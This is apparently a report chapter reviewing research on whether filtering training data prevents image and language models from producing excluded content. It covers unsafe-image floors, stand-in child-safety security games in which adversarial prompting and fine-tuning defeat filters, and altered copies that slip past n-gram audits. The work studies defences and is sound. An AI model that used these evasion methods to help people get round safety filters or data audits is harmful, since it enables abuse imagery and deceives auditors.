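The models in the experiments with drawn shapes are far simpler than the ones developers release. Testing what an audit does for a realistic text-to-image model requires training the same model several times and changing only the data. Friedrich and colleagues did this in *No Safe Dose* with their 1.2-billion-parameter image transformer. The current version of the paper adds several controls to the original May 2026 version and explains the results differently.

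### Seven datasets

The team collected 7.94 million captioned pictures from three public datasets. Other image generators, mostly FLUX models, had made all the pictures. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that checks pictures against a written safety policy, flagged 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe. The policy covers hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons and drugs, self-harm, cruelty to animals, and disasters.

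One training set left out every flagged picture, one kept them all, and two duplicated flagged pictures to raise their share. Three smaller sets helped separate the effect of the share of flagged pictures from the effect of their number. Each model trained for 100,000 steps with the same settings, then generated one picture for each of the 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts (those meant to elicit unsafe pictures). The table gives the share of outputs that LlavaGuard judged unsafe.

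| Training pictures | Flagged share | Flagged pictures | Unsafe, all prompts | Unsafe, adversarial prompts | Unsafe, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 8.24 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
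| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

Filtering clearly helps. Three other automatic classifiers gave different absolute rates, but all ranked the large datasets with 0%, 1.2% and 5% flagged images in the same order. Filtering didn't measurably reduce image quality. But the benefit is modest for a developer who wants to exclude something entirely. With adversarial prompts drawn at random from the test set, the query count Q is 9 for the model trained on the most flagged images and 15 for the model trained on none.

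On harmless prompts, about 1% of each model's images were flagged as unsafe, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to classifier error. A developer who tested only harmless prompts would see no difference between a model trained on a cleaned dataset and one trained on a dataset in which nearly a tenth of the images were unsafe.

The unsafe rate rises quickly at first and then levels off. The team summarised this with a fitted curve,

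q = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16),

where p is the flagged share and q the unsafe rate, both in percent. According to this curve, a filter that found 90% of the flagged pictures in the original dataset would bring the rate down to about 17.3%, and finding the rest would gain only another 0.7 points. The team trained no model with a share between 0% and 0.6%, however, so the curve is a guess in the range that matters most to a careful auditor.

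### Proportion and number

The same 96,000 flagged pictures led to more unsafe output in a dataset of one million than in one of 7.94 million. When flagged pictures made up 1.2% of the dataset, the effect was about the same at both sizes. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the proportion of unsafe pictures matters more than their number, at least above roughly a million pictures. They suspect that the higher rate of unsafe output with a dataset of 100,000 pictures comes from a lack of variety.

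Much of this follows from how long the models trained. Each step used 256 pictures, so every model processed 25.6 million, going through the largest datasets about three times and the million-picture ones about 26 times. A model therefore processed flagged pictures about 310,000 times when they made up 1.2% of the dataset and about 2.5 million times when they made up 9.6%, regardless of the dataset's size. The comparison doesn't show whether the proportion or the number of exposures matters.

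To separate the effect of the flagged share from that of total exposure to flagged pictures, the team trained another model for 200,000 steps on data with a flagged share of 0.6%. By the end, it had processed flagged pictures about as often as the 1.2% model had after normal training. Its unsafe rate was then 18.8%, compared with 20.0% for the 1.2% model on the same 4,000 prompts, and sampling error could account for the difference. The 0.6% model's rate had been 18.4% at 100,000 steps, so it hardly changed over the second half of training. This is better evidence that total exposure doesn't determine the unsafe rate, but it comes from a single run.

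### What remains at zero

With no flagged pictures in its training data, the model still produced unsafe outputs at a rate of 16.6%, but the rate varies a great deal with the request. Friedrich and colleagues examined 609 unsafe outputs that the model produced from a random sample of 4,000 prompts shortly before the end of its training. Of the 609 outputs, 154 came from prompts aimed at nudity. A sample of that size contains about 400 such prompts, so nearly two in five of them produced an unsafe picture.

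Whether a prompt produces an unsafe picture also depends heavily on chance. The team ran 256 prompts 16 times each, with different random noise each time. For 57% of the prompts, none of the pictures were unsafe, while for 40% some were and for 2% all were.

The cleaned model's remaining rate also varies between training runs. Over five training runs and five sets of random noise, it ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% and averaged 17.7%, compared with 21.8% for models trained on the original data. The first row of the published table repeats the first column, probably by mistake, so the exact spread is uncertain. Filtering still lowers the rate, but a difference of two or three percentage points between single runs means little.

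### Missed pictures

One possible cause of the floor is that LlavaGuard missed unsafe pictures in the training data. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, measured a detection rate of 91.4% on their own test pictures. If the same rate held here and all 96,000 flags were correct, about 9,000 unsafe pictures would have stayed in the data. Based on the fitted curve, those pictures would add about 0.7 points to the unsafe rate.

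Friedrich and colleagues tested this by training a new model only on pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe. The stricter filter removed another 14.7% of the data, and the floor fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. With two smaller datasets of 769,000 pictures each, the floor was 13.8% for the one filtered with all four classifiers and 15.3% for the one filtered with LlavaGuard alone.

The stricter filter is less strict than it sounds. Most of the extra removals came from one classifier, LlamaGuard-3, which flagged 12.8% of all the training pictures. Many of those pictures may have been harmless, because the classifier found only 0.56% of the unsafe pictures when Helff and colleagues tested it.

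The team also considers 1.0%, the share of pictures in the cleaned dataset that were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers, far too small to explain the floor. This is weaker evidence than the retraining, because a flagged share of 1.2% added four points in their experiment. Given the retraining results, missed pictures could explain the whole floor only if all four classifiers missed many of the same ones.

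To check whether generated training pictures caused the floor, the team trained a model on 1.49 million real pictures from the web, after LlavaGuard had removed 0.9% of the collection. The floor rose to 23.1%, so generated pictures don't cause it, and results based on them may be too optimistic about real data. But only LlavaGuard filtered the real pictures, so it is harder to rule out that some pictures it should have removed were left in.

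### The text encoder and other frozen components

In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the frozen text encoder, whose training text the audit didn't cover. If a prompt contains an injury term that is absent from the captions, the encoder may still place it close to words for blood, skin and cuts, and the image network may have learned to draw those things from permitted pictures.

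The team replaced the encoder with CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions, and then with a safety-trained version of CLIP. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues made this version in *Safe-CLIP* (2023), using 165,000 pairs of safe sentences and pictures, each with an unsafe counterpart. Their training moves the embedding of an unsafe sentence towards that of its safe counterpart, so that the encoder ignores the unsafe part of a request. The floor was 14.7% with ordinary CLIP and 9.6% with Safe-CLIP, so safety training accounts for about five points of the seven-point drop from the original encoder.

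The Safe-CLIP result doesn't show where the ability to draw unsafe pictures comes from. Safe-CLIP suppresses unsafe outputs with an encoder that drops the unsafe part of a request, so the image network may be just as capable of drawing unsafe pictures as before.

The team also looked for the unsafe meaning inside the original encoder. They averaged the embeddings of 400 unsafe prompts and, separately, of 400 safe prompts, took the difference between the two averages as an "unsafe direction", and removed that direction from every embedding before generating pictures. The unsafe rate was 15.6% without the removal and 16.8% with it, a difference within the margin of error. Removing a random direction instead gave 15.4%.

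In the current version, Friedrich and colleagues therefore no longer attribute the floor to the encoder and now suspect the image network. But the test rules out only one simple possibility. Nudity, weapons and cruelty to animals have little in common, so an encoder could easily represent them in different directions. It could also spread the description of an unsafe scene over many harmless words.

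A model with 3.6 billion parameters had a floor of 16.3%, almost the same as the smaller model's, so the floor probably does not depend much on model size in this range. The first version treated the similarity as a sign that the encoder, which both models shared, was responsible, but the result is equally compatible with a cause in the data or in the classifier that judges the outputs.

Auditing the encoder's own training data might not help much. Poppi and colleagues tested another CLIP model whose training data had been filtered for sexual and other unsafe content. They gave it unsafe sentences and had it choose the best match for each from a collection of safe and unsafe pictures. In one test with nude and pornographic pictures, it chose an unsafe picture 55.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the original CLIP, so it could still connect the words with the pictures.

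Besides the frozen text encoder, the team used other frozen networks during training to compare the model's pictures with the training pictures. One of them, DINOv2, had learned to recognise visual features from other data. Photoroom, which developed the model's architecture, describes a very similar training recipe in *PRX Part 3* (2026). The networks compare the model's output only with permitted pictures, so they can't expose the model to a forbidden one, but they may pass on a way of representing bodies and objects that makes new combinations easier. None of the controls tested this by replacing the networks.

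A frozen autoencoder would be another component with unaudited training data. Photoroom's recipe works directly on pixels, so it doesn't need one. *We’re open-sourcing our text-to-image model and the process behind it* (2025) describes an earlier Photoroom model that used the autoencoder from FLUX. Friedrich and colleagues don't say whether their model has an autoencoder.

### False alarms

Part of the floor may consist of harmless pictures that LlavaGuard wrongly judged unsafe. The results that Helff and colleagues report for their test pictures imply a false alarm rate of about 9.7%. If the same error rates applied to the pictures from adversarial prompts, the true unsafe share s would satisfy

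0.914 × s + 0.097 × (1 − s) = 0.183,

which gives s ≈ 10.5% instead of 18.3%. The error rates may well be different for generated pictures. On harmless prompts, LlavaGuard flagged only about 1% of the outputs, but a picture from an adversarial prompt is more likely to be a borderline case.

The half-trained models give another reason for caution. After 25,000 steps, LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the cleaned model's pictures as unsafe, more than twice the rate at the end of training. The rate for the model trained on the original data was 33.7% at that point. Since removing the unsafe training pictures barely changed the rate, LlavaGuard was probably flagging distorted bodies and other flaws in the unfinished models' pictures. Friedrich and colleagues noticed a similar problem when they fine-tuned one model for too long and its pictures degraded into artefacts that the classifier flagged.

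Distorted pictures are unlikely to explain the entire floor. The models with ordinary CLIP and Safe-CLIP scored almost the same on image quality, so they should have produced similar numbers of distorted pictures, yet their floors differ by five points. At least some of the flagged outputs must therefore depend on the unsafe meaning of the prompt. People who checked a sample of LlavaGuard's ratings, including some of generated pictures, also agreed with 88% of them. A human check of the cleaned model's outputs would settle the question more directly.

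### Composition

Friedrich and colleagues think the most likely cause of the remaining flagged outputs is that the image network combines parts it learned from safe pictures, as in the experiments with coloured shapes. For this model, they support that explanation by ruling out others, but they have not fully ruled out the text encoder or false alarms. None of their controls removes a particular part, such as bare skin, from the training pictures to see whether the rate of flagged outputs falls.

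A model seems to behave quite differently when its training images also lack the elements needed to compose the excluded category. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an image model trained on natural pictures without art. The researchers used van Gogh's paintings to search for an input that would make the model produce his style. The search failed, although the same method worked on Stable Diffusion. His brushwork is hard to assemble from photographs, whereas many unsafe pictures need only people, objects and poses that also appear in harmless ones.

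### Nudity, hate and self-harm

Filtering didn't affect all categories equally. LlavaGuard classified 4.5% of the outputs as nudity with the original training data and 2.7% with the cleaned data, a reduction of 40%. Hate and self-harm were both slightly more common after filtering, but the numbers are too small for the differences to be meaningful (self-harm images rose from 18 to 23).

According to Friedrich and colleagues, nudity requires specific visual knowledge, because a network has to learn from pictures what an unclothed body looks like. Hate depends more on context. In an example picture from Helff and colleagues, a person kneels on grass while another stands over them with an American flag. LlavaGuard classified the picture as unsafe because the pose could be humiliating. Grass, flags and kneeling people are harmless on their own, and no reasonable filter would remove them.

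Self-harm also has a simpler explanation, which is that the filter had very little to remove. Only about 0.2% of the flagged training pictures, roughly 190, belonged to this category. When the team raised the flagged share to 5%, it drew duplicates equally from all nine categories, so pictures in the rare ones were copied many more times. Self-harm then rose from 0.18% of outputs to 0.82%, and hate from 0.45% to 0.99%. Training data evidently does affect both categories when there is enough of it.

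The number of flagged pictures in a category poorly predicts how much removing them will reduce that category in a model's outputs. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the flagged pictures, but removing them lowered the corresponding outputs by only 0.8 points. The LlavaGuard filter allows many pictures of weapons, so a model trained on the remaining pictures can still learn what a rifle looks like. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, LlavaGuard assigned about 36,000 pictures to the weapons and drugs category and judged only 11,000 of them unsafe.

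### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Developers usually fine-tune an image model before release, and users often do so afterwards. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on Alchemist, a collection of about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers judged entirely safe. The unsafe rate rose in every case. The cleaned model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, level with the model whose training data had been 5% unsafe. Cleaning the data still had some effect, since the rate for the model with the largest flagged share rose to 32.2%.

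The first fine-tuning run went through the small collection about 1,600 times, which is extreme, but a run of 1,000 steps, one twentieth as long, raised the rate by the same 8.7 points. With Safe-CLIP, the rate rose by 9.4 points, from 9.2% to 18.6%, so the safer encoder still kept the rate lower but didn't prevent the increase.

Earlier studies had found that harmless fine-tuning can undo safety measures, but their models had been trained on unsafe pictures and then taught to suppress them. *SPQR* (2025) and *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) both report that suppressed content reappeared after such fine-tuning. In a small test in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), 12 of 43 pictures from an edited FLUX model lost their "safe" label. Fine-tuning may bring back what those models had learned before. The cleaned model in *No Safe Dose* was trained without flagged pictures,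 so its increase in unsafe output needs a different explanation.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on attractive pictures makes the model more capable and realistic, which would also fit the rising unsafe rates they found among 17 released models. Another possible cause is the switch from generated pictures in the original training to real ones in fine-tuning. The model trained on real pictures from the start had a floor of 23.1%, close to the 25.3% that the cleaned model reached. Whatever the cause, fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the developer audits the fine-tuning data as carefully as the original data.

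### How far the results apply

The experiments used one family of architectures and mostly generated pictures. They did not include reinforcement learning, which many developers use to improve image models after training. Nine tenths of the test prompts were adversarial, so the floor doesn't predict how often ordinary users will see unsafe pictures. It is still relevant to real requests, because many of the prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where users share image models and prompts.

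"Unsafe" here means anything that breaks LlavaGuard's broad policy, which by default includes a photograph of the September 11 attacks because it shows a disaster. If a developer wants to exclude only one cartoon character or one kind of illegal picture, the floor for that category could be much lower or higher than 16.6%. Friedrich and colleagues stress that they neither trained nor tested on illegal content, and that their figures are not evidence of whether a model produces it.

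Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models and provided computing resources for the study. The company has a commercial interest in how much filtering people expect from developers. The team has made the trained models, generated pictures and safety labels available for research, so outsiders can check the results, including how many flagged outputs are actually unsafe.

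## Image models trained without one part of a forbidden combination

If an image model makes forbidden pictures by combining permitted parts, a developer could try to remove one of those parts from the training data. Child-safety organisations have recommended this since 2024. They worry that a model will learn what children look like from family photographs and what sex looks like from adult pornography, and then combine the two.

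### Keeping children and adult sexual content apart

Thorn and another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human, wrote the guidelines with several technology companies. Under the guidelines, developers of open models should make "best efforts" to keep pictures, videos and recordings of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. A developer can comply by removing either the depictions of children or the adult sexual content. For software that makes people look younger, the guidelines allow no adult sexual content. They cite *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, the experiment with coloured shapes, as evidence that models can combine things that appeared only separately in their training data.

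According to the guidelines, separation should make misuse more difficult, with or without fine-tuning, and reduce the risk that a model produces an abuse image by accident. They don't claim that it will prevent such images, but they still give it their highest impact rating, reserved for "game-changing" interventions.

Ten companies committed to the principles behind the guidelines in April 2024: Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI, Mistral AI and Metaphysic, and the website Civitai. Invoke joined them in July. The wording that Thorn (2024) published is looser than the measure itself. The companies agreed to "address the risk" of having children alongside adult sexual content in their training data, which doesn't oblige them to separate the two. Stability AI went further in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* and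 promised to separate them in its image, video and audio datasets. The video company Runway instead uses several filters to avoid training on sexual content involving minors or adults, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Civitai had nothing to separate because, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report*, it hosts other people's models and trains none of its own.

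Outsiders know little about what the other companies have done. The charity Thorn wrote in *Safety by Design* (2025) that removing abuse images from training data "isn't enough" and that more companies needed measures against harmful combinations. This progress update relied partly on unverified data from the companies. In an interview with Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Creţu says that many companies publicly support the recommendations without disclosing which measures they have deployed or how well these work.

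### A security game with a harmless stand-in

Creţu and colleagues ran the first direct test of the proposal. They removed pictures of children from two datasets, trained image models on what was left, and tried to make the models draw a child wearing glasses. They used glasses as a stand-in for sexual content.

The test is a game between an attacker and the developer, like those used in cryptography. The attacker may first modify the model, and then chooses a prompt and a noise value. The model generates one picture, and a judge decides whether it shows what the attacker wanted. The attacker's probability of winning a round is the success rate r, which is used to calculate the query count Q. The judge can also require a particular age, a photographic style or the likeness of a particular person, and each added criterion makes the game harder to win.

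The standard for a good defence depends on how the developer releases the model. Customers of a closed service usually can't modify the model, so the developer needs Q to be very large. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, so Creţu and colleagues say modifying it should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch.

The team trained the denoising networks of Stable Diffusion models on CC3M and LAION-Face, with and without the filter, and kept the other parts frozen. Because the detector had missed some children, the team estimated that about 0.6% of the filtered CC3M pictures and 2.1% of the filtered LAION-Face pictures still showed a child. The filtered and unfiltered models started from the same parameters and were trained on the data in the same order. With the same prompt and noise, they often generated a similar person in a similar pose, which makes the effect of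 the filter easy to see.

The team recruited 1,135 people online to judge the pictures. Each rater saw 12 pictures from a single experiment, and each picture received about five ratings. Raters gave their confidence that a picture showed a child wearing glasses on a scale from −3 to 3. The success rate is the share of individual ratings above zero, so a picture that only some raters scored above zero counts as a partial success.

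### What the filtered models drew

The filter made the attacker's task only slightly harder. With a fixed list of simple descriptions, Q was 12 for the filtered CC3M model and 9 for the filtered LAION-Face model. Koltermann reports that filtering added at most about 10 queries, which implies a Q of about 2 for the unfiltered CC3M model. A Q of 2 requires a success rate of at least 78%, while a Q of 12 corresponds to about 23%.

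| Model and method | Q, CC3M | Q, LAION-Face | Average age, CC3M | Average age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, fixed list | about 2 | not stated | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, fixed list | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, automatic search for prompts | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned, fixed list | one more than unfiltered | same as unfiltered | 11.3 | 9.9 |

The ages are the raters' estimates for the pictures they accepted as successes. After adjusting for differences in style and quality, Creţu and colleagues found that the children in the filtered models' pictures looked seven to eight years older with the fixed list and about six and a half years older with the automatic search. Some of the filtered models' pictures were also more likely to look like drawings, paintings or dolls.

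This change in age affects how to interpret Q, because an average of 15 is close to the legal limit of 18, and raters can easily disagree about whether a person in a blurry picture is 16 or 20. The legal definition treats a picture of a 16-year-old the same as one of a 6-year-old, so the filtered models failed the test the team set. But if the judge had accepted only younger children, Q would have been higher, and filtering would probably have looked more protective. The paper gives no Q for that stricter game.

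The values for the automatic search don't include the attempts made during the search. The software generated and scored about 200 other pictures for each one that went to the raters. An attacker without a good starting prompt would have to make those attempts too.

Fine-tuning on pictures of children almost cancelled the filter's effect. The fine-tuning pictures did not need to show glasses, because the model had already learned about glasses from permitted data. The children in the resulting images still looked about three years older than those generated by the unfiltered models. The team also tried personalisation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a model to generate pictures of one particular person, and found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models. The team thought it unethical to show those pictures to outside raters, so only five of its members rated them,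 and a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

These experiments are better evidence about imperfect detection than about composition, because thousands of children remained in the smaller dataset and about half a million in the larger one, and some of them were probably wearing glasses. A filtered model may have learned the combination from missed pictures, or it may have learned about children from some pictures and glasses from others. It may also have started from adults and made them look younger, which would fit the higher ages. The ages may also be higher because the detector missed teenagers more often than small children. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train a model on data with no children at all.

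### Absences that held against prompting

In an older experiment, OpenAI researchers removed pictures of all people, not just children, from the training data. For *GLIDE* (2021), a paper on an early text-to-image model, they labelled several thousand random training pictures by hand and used the labels to build a filter for people and human-like objects. They wanted the filter to work for all kinds of people in all kinds of surroundings, which face detectors often fail to do. They found no people in the filtered pictures they checked. According to Creţu and colleagues, the researchers then could not prompt the model trained on the filtered data to produce any picture of a person, harmful or harmless.

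A manual check of this kind can't show that no people remained. By the rule of three, people could still appear in up to 0.3% of the dataset even if a sample of 1,000 pictures contained none. Any that did remain were too few for the model to learn to draw people on request, at least with the prompts the researchers tried. Leaving out all people also removes the closest substitutes, such as adults, whom a model could turn into teenagers just by changing their proportions.

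Creţu and colleagues accept that removing people from the training data may be enough to prevent direct misuse through prompts. But few developers would do this, because a model that can't draw people is far less useful than any commercial image generator.

Their own test of a perfect absence used Sprigatito, a Pokémon that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The team tried the character's name and 20 descriptions of it, five times each, and the model never produced it. About 100 failures imply that such prompts succeed at most around 3% of the time, so Q could still be as low as 100. A specific character is also unusually hard to produce, since a similar green cat doesn't count. After adding Sprigatito to the model by fine-tuning, the team got pictures of it wearing glasses in 85 to 87 of 100 attempts.

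In a variation, the researchers replaced the character's name, "gatito", with a meaningless string of letters, because the word is Spanish for a small cat and might have helped the model. The fine-tuned model could draw the character and place it in a forest, but it often failed to add the glasses. More extensive fine-tuning solved this problem too. A model may therefore learn a missing concept before it can combine that concept freely with others, but in this test the delay didn't give lasting protection.

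### A model without paintings

*Opt-In Art* comes closer to fully testing whether clean data leads to clean outputs, because its researchers dealt with the other parts of the model as well as the pictures. They started with a collection of photographs and removed those with art-related words in the caption or a high similarity score for terms such as "painting", which left 9.11 million. They trained the autoencoder from scratch on photographs. For the text encoder, they chose BERT, a language model trained only on text, because the usual CLIP encoder is trained on pictures too and might carry over knowledge of art. BERT's training data probably included text about van Gogh, but it included none of his paintings.

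In a random sample of 10,000 pictures from before filtering, one of the researchers found 315 with some kind of art, including 36 with paintings. In a sample of the same size from after filtering, 71 contained art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, and none contained paintings. Up to 0.03% of the filtered pictures, or about 2,700, could still contain a painting. Even so, a search for inputs that would produce van Gogh's style failed.

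The researchers then added styles by fine-tuning the model on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. In 76.2% of comparisons, participants thought its pictures matched the artist's style better than those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. The painter Alan Kenny allowed the team to imitate his work from 11 examples. He said people who knew his art would recognise him in the results, and called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time."

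Excluding art from the training data did make it harder to imitate a style without further training. StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture this way, reached a style similarity of 0.47 with Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 with the art-free model. Fine-tuning, which needs only a handful of pictures, brought the art-free model to 0.34. The team concludes that restricting training data may not be enough to protect an artist's style.

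The team estimated which training pictures had most influenced the new artworks. The top five were all paintings for a Picasso imitation, but all ordinary photographs for imitations of Matisse and Lichtenstein. The method is approximate, but the result suggests the model combined a little knowledge of a style with a great deal of general knowledge about the world. Auditing a dataset for one excluded category leaves that general knowledge in place.

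### Mothers and playgrounds

Removing pictures of children from a dataset also removes whatever else those pictures show. Creţu and colleagues asked their models for pictures of a woman, a mother and a playground, 50 times each, and had people judge the results. For the LAION-Face model, filtering reduced the raters' confidence that they were looking at a playground by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale. The CC3M model showed no clear drop. This is probably because LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children. More than half of the pictures in CC3M show no people, so many pictures of empty playgrounds stayed in the data.

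The mothers changed differently. Koltermann reports that the unfiltered models often drew them with babies, and that the babies disappeared after filtering, as expected. But the women also looked 12.5 years older with CC3M and 8.8 years older with LAION-Face. On CC3M, raters were more confident that the filtered model's pictures showed an adult woman, perhaps because the model no longer had to draw a child as well. The team also noticed more mothers with head coverings, but didn't measure this.

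The filter removed more than a quarter of each dataset, so its false alarms may have caused these changes. Creţu and colleagues therefore trained further models with filters that raised fewer false alarms. With LAION-Face, the mothers no longer looked significantly older. With CC3M they still did, and the model now produced fewer recognisable playgrounds than the one trained on unfiltered data. The team had only one model for each filter, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

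A standard measure of overall picture quality changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons. A developer who checked only that measure could conclude that filtering did no harm, and learn about the problems with images of mothers and playgrounds from users. The team expects larger datasets to make the affected subjects easier for a model to draw again, because more examples would remain after filtering. It doesn't expect larger datasets to correct the shift in how those subjects look, because the filter would still remove some kinds of mothers more often than others.

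### Doubts about the stand-in

The experiment can't show how easily a filtered model would produce an actual abuse image. Creţu and colleagues concede that such an image is more complex than a portrait of a child in glasses. Their test covers only pictures of clothed people with faces. Testing a more complex stand-in might require larger models, because a small model might fail to draw it even without filtering.

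Using children wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse images could make filtering look weaker than it is. Children wearing glasses are common in ordinary photographs, so the pictures the filter missed probably included complete examples of the target. If a developer had removed all abuse images and most other pictures of children, a model would have to combine the concepts itself, with few examples of children to learn from. The experiment could also make filtering look stronger than it is, because commercial models are larger, learn from far more data, and may combine concepts more easily than the team's small models. The law prevents researchers from measuring which effect is greater.

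Even with a legal target, the judges often disagreed about what they saw. Creţu and colleagues infer that it would be extremely hard to write a rule for deciding which pictures are abuse images, and that preventing every such image might not even be a decidable goal. They suggest that developers instead try to make a model useless to offenders. This aim is more practical, but researchers know too little about what offenders would accept to say when a developer has achieved it.

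### Raising the cost of misuse

Supporters of filtering can argue that an imperfect defence is still worth having. The filter cut the success rate on CC3M from roughly 78% to 23%, which may matter for people who aren't trying to misuse the model. If the word "mother" no longer produces a baby, a model is probably also less likely to add a child to a sexual picture by accident. Nobody has tested this directly, but Thorn claims it as one of the benefits of separation.

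The gain on its own is small against a determined user of a closed service. If each picture takes ten seconds, the user needs 20 seconds when Q is 2 and two minutes when Q is 12.

Filtering can be more valuable in combination with other safeguards. Suppose that a service detects 20% of forbidden requests, whatever the model would have drawn, and closes the user's account the first time it detects one. The probability that a user obtains the picture before losing the account is then

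0.8 × r / (1 − 0.8 × (1 − r)).

With r at 78%, the attacker has a 76% chance of succeeding before being caught, and with r at 23% the chance is 48%. If better filtering brought r down to 1%, it would be only 4%. The chance falls because filtering forces the attacker to make more attempts, and each attempt is another opportunity to catch them. These figures assume that the attacker has a single account. With five accounts and r at 23%, the attacker would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Creţu and colleagues point out that offenders are highly motivated and may well use several accounts or share costs.

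The argument that filtering makes misuse harder is much weaker for an open-weight model. Someone running the model on their own computer has no account that a provider could close, and fine-tuning took less than an hour in the experiments. One person can also fine-tune the model and share it with others. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters for pictures of children offer limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Thorn directs its advice to separate children from adult sexual content specifically to developers of open models, where the experiment found the least benefit.

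The experiment tested only one way of following that advice. A developer could instead remove the adult sexual content, or pay people to check for children by hand. Creţu and colleagues think that a better detector, even one that still missed some pictures of children, might leave so few that prompting alone would no longer work. They also suggest identifying which pictures contribute most to a model's ability to draw children, so that developers can focus on removing those; a picture of a child far away in a crowd may contribute very little.

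*Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues from Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, lists 15 open problems. One is to what degree partial cleaning can guarantee that a model is unable to depict child sexual abuse. Two others are how to stop a model from combining high-risk concepts and how to make it resist harmful fine-tuning.

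## Language and genome models trained without a body of text or knowledge

Researchers can test deletion more exactly with text than with pictures, because a program can compare a model's output with a deleted passage token by token, without relying on human raters. They can also use text to study the exclusion of knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen.

### Passages that come back after deletion

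Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, deleted passages that a model had memorised from the training data, trained a new model from scratch, and checked whether the new model could still write them. They used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and models built like GPT-2.

1. Train a model on 33.6 billion tokens.
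2. Give it the first 25 tokens of every training document, let it continue with the most likely token each time, and record the cases in which it reproduces the next 25 tokens exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 passages.
3. Delete these passages from the data. The filter looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. With n = 50, it deletes only exact copies of a whole passage. With n = 5, it deletes every stretch of 50 tokens that has even five consecutive tokens in common with one of the passages.
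4. Train a new model on the remaining data and repeat the completion test.

After exact copies were deleted, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages, which would be about 60,000 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. The n = 5 filter reduced the share to about 1%, or roughly 1,500 passages, but it deleted about 31% of all training tokens, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter.

Most of the passages that survived the exact filter did so because the audit missed near-duplicates of them. Many websites generate pages from templates, such as pages on the history of a surname or the phase of the moon on a given date. Deleting one such page leaves others that differ only in a name or a number. Liu and colleagues picked a few of the surviving passages at random and searched the original data for similar text. They found near-duplicates of every one, each with a small difference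 that had kept the filter from matching it.

The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The model generalises here, since anyone who knows Roman numerals can continue the sequence without having seen that particular page. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave the surviving passages to the original GPT-2 and to a model trained on a different part of FineWeb-Edu. The stricter the filter, the larger the share of surviving passages these models could also complete. The check is imperfect because the other models may have seen pages from the same templates.

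Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model recreated a distinctive text without a near-copy or an obvious pattern to work from. This is good evidence that a small model can't write a particular novel or leaked document if every version of it is missing from the training data. But their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and the test counted only the most likely continuation. Sampling thousands of random continuations might recover more of the deleted passages.

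### Why overlap is a poor definition of being "in the data"

To say that a text is absent from a dataset, an auditor needs a rule for when two texts count as the same. Liu and colleagues examine a rule under which a text is a member of the dataset if it shares at least one n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) with any document in it. If n is large, near-copies count as absent. For example, a copy that differs from the original in every fifth token shares no five-token sequence with it, although 80% of the tokens are identical. If n is small, almost every text counts as present, because ordinary phrases occur everywhere. No choice of n works well, since the filter with n = 5 deleted nearly a third of the data and the model could still produce 1% of the passages.

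Liu and colleagues then showed how to exploit this rule. They chose target texts too recent for the models to have seen, including excerpts from a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on altered copies that shared no n-gram of the chosen length with the target. Many models then reproduced the target almost exactly, and in one test even the smallest reproduced it word for word. Larger models generally did better. An auditor who searched the fine-tuning data for n-grams of that length shared with the target would have found none.

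A better measure of similarity would catch some of these copies, but Liu and colleagues think the problem is more basic than the choice of measure. Only someone who has the text can make such copies, so the dataset contains information about the text even though no fragment is long enough to count as a match. A rule that compares files and ignores how people produced them can't account for this. For example, a French edition of an English novel shares hardly any n-grams with the original, but a model trained on the French edition that can translate could reproduce much of the English text's content.

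Liu and colleagues failed to produce the same effect with ordinary web text, where there were simpler explanations for all the passages the model reproduced. The altered copies are therefore mainly a problem for an auditor who doesn't trust the developer.

### Addresses and other arbitrary strings

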